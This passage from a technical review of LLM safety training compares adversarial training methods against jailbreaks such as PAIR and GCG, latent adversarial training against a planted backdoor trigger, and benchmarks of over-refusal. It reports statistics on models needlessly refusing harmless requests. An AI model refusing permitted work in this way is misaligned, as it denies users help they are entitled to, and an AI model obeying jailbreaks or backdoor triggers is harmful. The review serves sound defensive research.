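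Neither paraphrasing requests nor perturbing their embeddings is enough alone. When models were trained on unperturbed paraphrases, at least one attack still succeeded on 70 to 100 per cent of requests, depending on the model. On Zephyr, MixAT did better at eight of nine mixing ratios than DualAT, which trains on paraphrases and perturbed plain requests in separate batches. This suggests that perturbing the paraphrases themselves helps. Updating the attacks as the model learns also seems to help. Preparing them all in advance on the original model raised the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeded from 25.0 to 52.5 per cent on Llama-3-8B.

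MixAT's resistance to PAIR is only a moderate test of transfer, because PAIR also writes readable, persuasive rewordings. Against GCG, which was absent from training, MixAT did no better than CAT on Zephyr and did worse on Llama-3-8B. Adding GCG suffixes to a tenth of the training data reduced GCG's success rate to 2.5 per cent on both models, but raised the estimated cost of training Zephyr from about \$11 to \$80.

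The last column of the table raises doubts about how much of this safety is useful. On three of the four models, MixAT answered fewer than half of the harmless XSTest prompts, and CAT did about as badly. But worst-case ASR is not tightly linked to the share of harmless prompts answered. Three MixAT runs on Zephyr that differed only in their random seed had the same worst-case ASR, 12.5 per cent, but answered 62.8, 74.0 and 88.4 per cent of the harmless prompts.

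### Perturbing the hidden layers

Latent adversarial training (LAT) applies the perturbation deeper in the model. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) perturb the residual stream at four layers, only at the prompt's token positions. They reason that hidden layers represent more abstract concepts than embeddings do, so a small perturbation there might imitate many different jailbreaks.

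For jailbreaks, they combine LAT with SFT on refusals, a term that pushes harmful answers down, and embedding perturbations like those in CAT. A further loss on harmless conversations preserves helpfulness, either by SFT or by penalising the KL divergence from the original model. The KL version generally worked better. On Llama-3-8B, the results were:

| Training | ASR, PAIR | ASR, prefilling | ASR, GCG | MMLU |
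|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.9% | 48.8% | 19.7% | 63.8% |
| Refusal training without perturbations | 14.3% | 13.5% | 3.9% | 63.9% |
| Refusal training with embedding perturbations and LAT | 3.3% | 6.8% | 0.9% | 61.3% |

The experiment on this model does not isolate the effect of LAT because it had no run with embedding perturbations alone. The team did include such a run on Llama-2-7B, but PAIR already succeeded only 3.0 per cent of the time on that model and GCG 1.9 per cent, so LAT had little to improve. Independent results are also mixed. *MixAT* reports that at least one attack worked on 40.0 per cent of requests to the published LAT version of Llama-3-8B, but on 67.5 per cent of requests to a version its team retrained with the public code.

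Sheshadri and colleagues also built a DPO version. The inner step minimises the DPO loss with the two answers swapped, which makes the model prefer the harmful one, and the outer step applies ordinary DPO under that perturbation. A second DPO loss, computed without perturbations, uses pairs of more and less helpful answers. They tested this version on backdoors, which are secret trigger phrases that someone has trained a model to obey, but not on jailbreaks.

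A reward model that gives safer answers higher scores rated the original model's answers to the trigger "SpyL4bb" at −6.95 on average, compared with −1.27 after DPO and 2.78 after DPO with LAT. The training data did not contain the trigger, so perturbing a model internally during training can prepare it for a prompt that nobody has found. However, a backdoor is a single planted weakness, so this does not show that the DPO version would resist the many kinds of jailbreak.

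### Giving hard examples more weight

WARDEN, the method that Zhang and colleagues proposed in May 2026, leaves the attacks alone and changes how training averages their losses. CAT, CAPO and MixAT give every example in a batch of size $B$ equal weight. WARDEN looks for the weighting that makes the loss worst, among those within a KL divergence $R$ of equal weights. This is equivalent to replacing the average of the losses $L_i$ with

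$$\min_{\tau \ge \kappa}\Big\{(\tau-\kappa)R + \tau \log\Big(\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B} e^{L_i/\tau}\Big)\Big\},$$

where $\kappa$ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. Each example's weight in the gradient is then proportional to $e^{L_i/\tau}$. If three examples have a loss of 1 and a fourth has a loss of 3, the fourth gets 71 per cent of the weight at $\tau = 1$ but only 29 per cent at $\tau = 10$.

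The table compares the original methods with the version of WARDEN that solves for the best $\tau$ at every step. ASR is the average over plain requests, human-written jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG.

| Model | Base method | ASR | ASR with WARDEN | Harmless requests answered | The same, with WARDEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | CAT | 7.5% | 6.3% | 90.0% | 97.5% |
| | CAPO | 22.6% | 12.1% | 97.5% | 47.5% |
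| Mistral-7B | CAT | 10.0% | 5.8% | 100.0% | 95.0% |
| | CAPO | 44.1% | 20.6% | 97.5% | 95.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | CAT | 10.6% | 6.5% | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| | CAPO | 0.0% | 0.1% | 85.0% | 97.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | CAT | 6.3% | 4.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The largest gains were for CAPO on Zephyr and Mistral, where many attacks had succeeded against the original method. But on Zephyr, the model also began to refuse more than half of the simple harmless requests. This happened with CAPO's reference model still in place, so the reference model does not reliably prevent over-refusal when training concentrates on the hardest attacks. Another version, which learns $\tau$ gradually, reduced MixAT's attack success rate on Zephyr from 1.25 per cent to zero.

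These tests omit PAIR and the other attacks that rewrite the request to suit the defended model, which CAT resisted least. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that giving more weight to hard examples cannot guarantee protection against attacks very different from those in training. If no perturbation in a batch resembles a rewritten prompt, reweighting the batch will not add one.

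## Keeping the model helpful on harmless requests

Many of these defences made models refuse harmless requests more often. Most of the evidence comes from XSTest and OR-Bench, where models' refusal rates depend heavily on how the researchers chose the prompts.

### How the tests choose their prompts

Röttger and colleagues wrote XSTest's 250 harmless questions by hand, 25 for each of ten ways a harmless question can resemble a harmful one. Some use a word that can also mean something harmful, such as "coke" in a question about where to buy a can of coke. Others ask about violence in a video game, the definition of a crime or a fictional character's private details. The 200 harmful contrasts change as little of the wording as possible, so a model that reacts to single words will do badly on one set or the other.

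Three of the researchers labelled the answers by hand as compliance, full refusal or partial refusal. A partial refusal might object to violence and then suggest ways to kill time at an airport. With Meta's original system prompt, Llama 2 fully refused 38.0 per cent of the harmless questions and partially refused another 21.6 per cent. A program that looked for stock phrases counted 48.4 per cent of the answers as refusals, and GPT-4 counted 36.0 per cent. The refusal rate for the same answers can therefore range from 36 to about 60 per cent, depending on the labelling method and whether partial refusals count.

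Röttger and colleagues attribute most of these refusals to lexical overfitting. If the word "kill" appears almost only in harmful requests in the safety data, a model can learn to refuse any request that contains it.

Cui and colleagues used Mixtral 8x7B, a model with few safety restrictions, to write the requests in OR-Bench. It generated 2,000 harmful requests in each of ten categories and rewrote each one as five requests that were meant to be harmless but still sound suspicious. Three other models then voted on whether each rewrite was harmless. In a check against expert labels, the three models wrongly passed 16 per cent of the harmful rewrites. Because few rewrites were harmful to begin with, the team estimates that at most about 1.8 per cent of the final 80,000 are harmful.

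The hard subset contains about 1,000 of these prompts that several leading models had refused. Choosing prompts this way inflates refusal rates, and Claude 2.1 refused 73 per cent of the full set but 99.8 per cent of the hard subset. The selection may also have concentrated the remaining harmful prompts in the subset, since models ought to refuse those. Even if only 1.8 per cent of the 80,000 prompts are harmful, that is 1,440 prompts, more than the subset contains, so some refusals in it may be correct.

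### From a refusal rate to real traffic

Neither test estimates how often a model refuses ordinary requests. Cui and colleagues note that random samples of natural prompts produce very few refusals, so they generated suspicious ones. They consider the full set a better guide to normal use than the hard subset, but every prompt in the full set began as a harmful request. Some XSTest questions are also unlikely to come up in practice. GPT-4 fully refused 16 of the 250 questions, and 13 of those 16 asked for fictional characters' private details.

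The tests do not measure answer quality. XSTest counts any direct attempt to answer as compliance, even if the answer is inaccurate or irrelevant. Röttger and colleagues warn that a good score does not prove that a model is well calibrated, although a bad score does reveal a specific weakness. XSTest has also become too easy to separate some strong models, as Llama-3-70B already answered nearly all of the test's harmless questions.

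Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 10,000 are harmless but look suspicious and 1,000 are jailbreaks. The table uses the average rates that Irpan and colleagues measured on Gemini 2.5 Flash in their consistency-training experiments.

| Training | Jailbreaks stopped, of 1,000 | Harmless requests refused, of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 425 | 620 |
| ACT | 619 | 1,170 |
| SFT on an older model's answers | 874 | 1,490 |
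| BCT | 943 | 2,450 |
| DPO | 942 | 2,620 |

BCT stops 324 more attacks than ACT but wrongly refuses 1,280 more requests, or about four for each extra attack stopped. Moving from ACT to SFT on the older answers adds only about 1.3 wrong refusals per extra attack stopped, while moving from there to BCT adds about 14.

The results depend strongly on the assumed traffic. With 1,000 suspicious-looking requests instead of 10,000, BCT would wrongly refuse only 128 more requests than ACT, while still stopping 324 more attacks. The example also assumes that the model answers all 989,000 ordinary requests. If BCT made it refuse one in a thousand of these, there would be 989 more wrong refusals, which neither benchmark would detect.

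The measured rates are uncertain too, because Irpan and colleagues used fewer than 200 harmless prompts. Their 95 per cent confidence intervals correspond to 1,620 to 3,350 wrong refusals for BCT and 580 to 1,820 for ACT. Attackers can also try again after a refusal. If attempts succeed independently at the measured rates, an attacker with three tries succeeds at least once 76 per cent of the time against ACT and 16 per cent against BCT. Harmless users can try again as well, though some will give up.

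### Retain data, benign pairs and a drift penalty

Developers have three main ways to preserve helpfulness during safety training. They can run SFT on retain data, add preference pairs in which an answer beats a refusal, or penalise the model for drifting from the reference model on harmless prompts. One form of the drift penalty is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{drift}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[\text{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x') \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x')\big)\big],$$

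where $x'$ is a harmless prompt. It is closely related to SFT. If the reference model writes the retain answers itself, the average SFT loss on a prompt is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x')\big] = \text{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x') \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x')\big) + H\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x')\big).$$

The last term is the entropy of the reference model's answers, which training cannot change, so with enough sampled answers both losses train the model towards the same behaviour. The penalty can give a less noisy signal because it compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens, whereas SFT uses only the tokens in the sampled answer.

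The methods differ more when the original model already refuses too often. If it refuses a question about poisonous mushrooms 30 per cent of the time, the drift penalty is lowest when the trained model does the same. SFT on a good answer pushes the refusal rate towards zero. Training on a benign pair also discourages refusal, but it only requires the answer to become more likely relative to the refusal, so it teaches the model little about what makes an answer good.

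| Method | What it protects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on retain data | Skills and topics that the examples cover, if the answers are good | Harmless prompts unlike the examples, and mistakes in the answers themselves |
| Pairs that prefer an answer to a refusal | Willingness to answer prompts like those in the pairs | Answer quality, and the answer's own probability, which displacement can still lower |
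| Penalty for drift | The original model's content, style and accuracy on the prompts used | Needless refusals that the original model already gave, and prompts outside the penalty's data |

DPO's built-in comparison with a reference model is a weaker safeguard than the explicit penalty because it applies only to the prompts in the preference pairs.

Benign pairs also usefully counteract safety pairs. "I'm sorry" may open the preferred answer to a harmful request and the dispreferred answer to a harmless one. Where the two prompts share features, their opposing effects on the probability of those words partly cancel. The remaining effect depends on the differences between the prompts, which the model needs to learn. This should work best when the two prompts are nearly alike. Tava instead took harmless prompts from Alpaca, a set of general instructions, which may do less to teach a model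 the boundary between harmful and harmless requests.

Comparing all three methods on the same model would help developers choose among them. Sheshadri and colleagues compared only two, the KL penalty and SFT, and the KL penalty generally did better.

### Choosing the harmless examples

Early work focused mainly on how much safety data to add. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) found that adding a few hundred safety demonstrations, 3 per cent of the training data, made LLaMA models much safer without a significant loss on standard benchmarks. Models trained on too many demonstrations began to refuse harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones.

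The 2024 WildJailbreak dataset, from *WildTeaming at Scale*, addressed this by including as many harmless prompts of this kind as harmful ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) calls adding suspicious-looking prompts with helpful answers the most straightforward remedy for over-refusal, but concludes that simple changes to training have not brought substantial improvements.

The development history in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* suggests that well-chosen examples can do more than general ones. The team first added many more refusals without adding general data, and the model refused half of the harmless test prompts. The next two versions added general data and then targeted examples of helpful answers:

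| Version | General examples | Targeted helpful examples | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 200 | 145 | 16 of 16 | 17 of 34 |
| Third | 1,700 | 145 | 14 of 16 | 8 of 34 |
| Fourth | 1,700 | 280 | 15 of 16 | 4 of 34 |

Adding 1,500 general examples prevented nine needless refusals, and adding 135 targeted ones prevented four more. Some of the targeted additions were repeated examples about people in crisis, included because the third version still refused requests such as how to help a friend in distress. The team's later scan of data mixtures also suggests that targeted examples helped. With about 10 per cent general data and 280 targeted examples, the model refused 11 of the 34 harmless prompts. The second version, which had a similar share of general data but 145 targeted examples, refused 17.

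Each result comes from a single training run evaluated on a tiny test. The team also added the crisis examples after seeing the model fail on such requests, so the last improvement in the table may be overstated. Even on the larger final test, the 95 per cent interval for the fourth version's over-refusal rate runs from 5.8 to 14.3 per cent.

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) suggests that targeted examples help because safety training can link particular cues in a prompt to refusal, and harmless examples containing the same cues weaken that link. When the harmless data was less similar to these cues, the model refused more harmless requests but also resisted more attacks. With closely matched data, ASR on HEx-PHI still fell from 84.55 to 9.70 per cent, so the model kept most of the gain in safety while refusing fewer harmless requests.

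However, harmless training data can weaken a model's refusals. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes an experiment in which He and colleagues picked harmless examples that resembled harmful data in the model's internal representations or gradients. Fine-tuning on them made the model less safe. Borderline examples resemble harmful data by design, so a developer who adds them should also include refusals of similar requests that are harmful.

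### What developers of released models report

Meta's report on Llama 3 (2024) describes an early use of combined training in a widely used model. Meta trained with DPO plus a likelihood term on the preferred answers, much like the SFT term in the summed loss, and included borderline prompts in its safety data. Cui and colleagues found that Llama-2-70B refused 96.0 per cent of the prompts in the hard subset, Llama-3-70B 37.7 per cent and Llama-3.1-70B 3.0 per cent.

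They caution that the newer models also answered more of the harmful prompts, so part of the improvement came from refusing less of everything. Meta also changed much else between generations, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the likelihood term or the borderline data. Size also mattered, as the smaller Llama-3.1-8B refused 31.0 per cent. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues note that the developers of Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Tulu 3 used preference datasets that often contain millions of examples. Results from a few hundred pairs may not hold at that scale.

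The Manacá report gives a more detailed account of a small released model. Its authors ran their model and four other Portuguese models on the same 218 harmful and 184 harmless requests. Two comparisons stand out:

- Manacá and Tucano2-qwen each refused 17 harmless requests, but not one of these was the same. Manacá refused 97.2 per cent of the harmful requests, while Tucano2-qwen refused 70.6 per cent.
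- Tucano-2b4 refused 21.2 per cent of the harmless requests but only 14.7 per cent of the harmful ones, so its needless refusals bought very little safety.

Two models with the same over-refusal rate can therefore turn away different users and differ greatly in safety.

### Rewarding safe help

OpenAI's safe-completion training changes what counts as a good answer. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a weakness of o3, an earlier OpenAI model trained to either comply or refuse. o3 gave full details when asked a neutrally worded technical question about igniting fireworks material from a distance, but refused to give the same information when the wording sounded slightly more suspicious. Its response depended more on the user's apparent intent than on the danger of the answer itself.

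The new method has two stages. For SFT, the team gives a reasoning model each prompt along with OpenAI's written safety policy and records the model's reasoning and answer. The model being trained learns to reproduce both without seeing the policy. It learns three kinds of response: a direct answer, a general answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal that explains itself and offers alternatives.

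The second stage is reinforcement learning. One reward model scores the answer's safety $s$ and another its helpfulness $h$, both from 0 to 1, and the reward is their product:

$$r = h \cdot s.$$

A response can be helpful by offering useful alternatives as well as by answering the question directly. The scores below are invented and are for a question that could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose.

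| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full operational detail | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Flat refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| General explanation with safe alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Detailed answer with a minor violation | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |

A flat refusal earns little reward, whereas in AdvGRPO a flat refusal of a reworded harmful request can earn the full reward. The last row shows a possible weakness of the product. If the safety model penalises a minor violation too lightly, training can favour an answer with that violation over a fully safe one.

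OpenAI compared safe-completion training with refusal training on two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. A reasoning model judged their answers to about 9,000 prompts on sensitive topics from ChatGPT traffic. The safe-completion model's answers were safer when the user's intent was unclear, and about equally safe otherwise, except that it gave slightly more unsafe answers to malicious requests about illegal activity. The team thinks these extra failures were probably less severe.

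Helpfulness rose only slightly on harmless and ambiguous prompts, but on malicious prompts it rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. The scale explains much of the larger gain, because it gives a flat refusal the lowest score and gives more points for safety information or alternatives, which the new training also rewards. The judge also scored helpfulness only for safe answers.

Outside reviewers broadly agreed with these results. They read answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal activity without seeing OpenAI's policy, and rated 90 per cent of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87 per cent for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful 53 per cent of the time and the refusal-trained model's 30 per cent of the time. OpenAI ran all these tests itself, and none used an attacker that adapts to the trained model.

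The approach does not help every harmless user. GPT-5, which OpenAI trained this way, declined to give the figures in the fireworks question and instead suggested safety standards, manufacturers' data and certified equipment. o3 would have given a professional with a permit a direct answer. XSTest would also count GPT-5's answer as a full refusal if the question were one of its harmless prompts, because the answer offers only alternatives.

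Other developers and researchers have taken a similar approach. Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI cite Anthropic's system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which describes a preference for responses that comply with policy and are more helpful. *ALTSTEER* (2026) notes that post-training research more widely has shifted from bare refusals to explanations and safer alternatives, although its own method keeps the refusal and makes it more constructive.

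### How much of the trade-off is avoidable

Cui and colleagues provide the broadest evidence that models that refuse more harmful prompts also refuse more harmless ones. Across 32 models, the rank correlation between the two refusal rates was 0.89 (1 would mean identical rankings). Telling a model to be both helpful and safe also raised both rates, and GPT-3.5-turbo's rose by about 35 percentage points on harmful prompts and 55 on harmless ones. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* describes this tension as inherent, because a model that refuses more broadly blocks more attacks but also refuses harmless requests with similar wording.

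Some conflict between safety and helpfulness is unavoidable if a model sees only the text of a request. Suppose 100 people send the same question and five of them intend harm. Refusing turns away 95 people with good reasons to ask, and a full answer helps the other five. Training cannot teach the model to tell the two groups apart, because their wording is identical. Röttger and colleagues also argue that some over-refusal may be worth accepting. For example, a developer might train a model to refuse certain requests about violence in fiction to block jailbreaks that rely on a fictional setting.

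But a correlation across finished models does not limit what training can achieve. GPT-4-turbo and the last GPT-3.5-turbo in the comparison each refused 12.7 per cent of the hard subset, yet GPT-4-turbo was much safer. The instruction to be helpful and safe had a different effect on Mistral's large model, which refused about 20 percentage points more of the harmful prompts but only about 10 points more of the harmless ones.

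Other experiments support the same conclusion. MixAT runs that differed only in their random seed were equally safe but refused very different numbers of harmless prompts. Adding borderline examples removed most of the needless refusals that Decoupled Refusal Training had caused. DOOR's claim that longer training removes the trade-off is weaker evidence, because later tests did not confirm it.

Irpan and colleagues expect that a suitable data mix would fix the over-refusal in their experiments, but they did not test this. Evidence from other models makes this plausible for questions like those in XSTest, which a careful reader can easily recognise as harmless. It is much less plausible for requests that legitimate and malicious users word the same way. For those, a partial answer can reduce the harm from both refusing legitimate users and helping malicious ones, but some legitimate users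 will still get less detail than they need.
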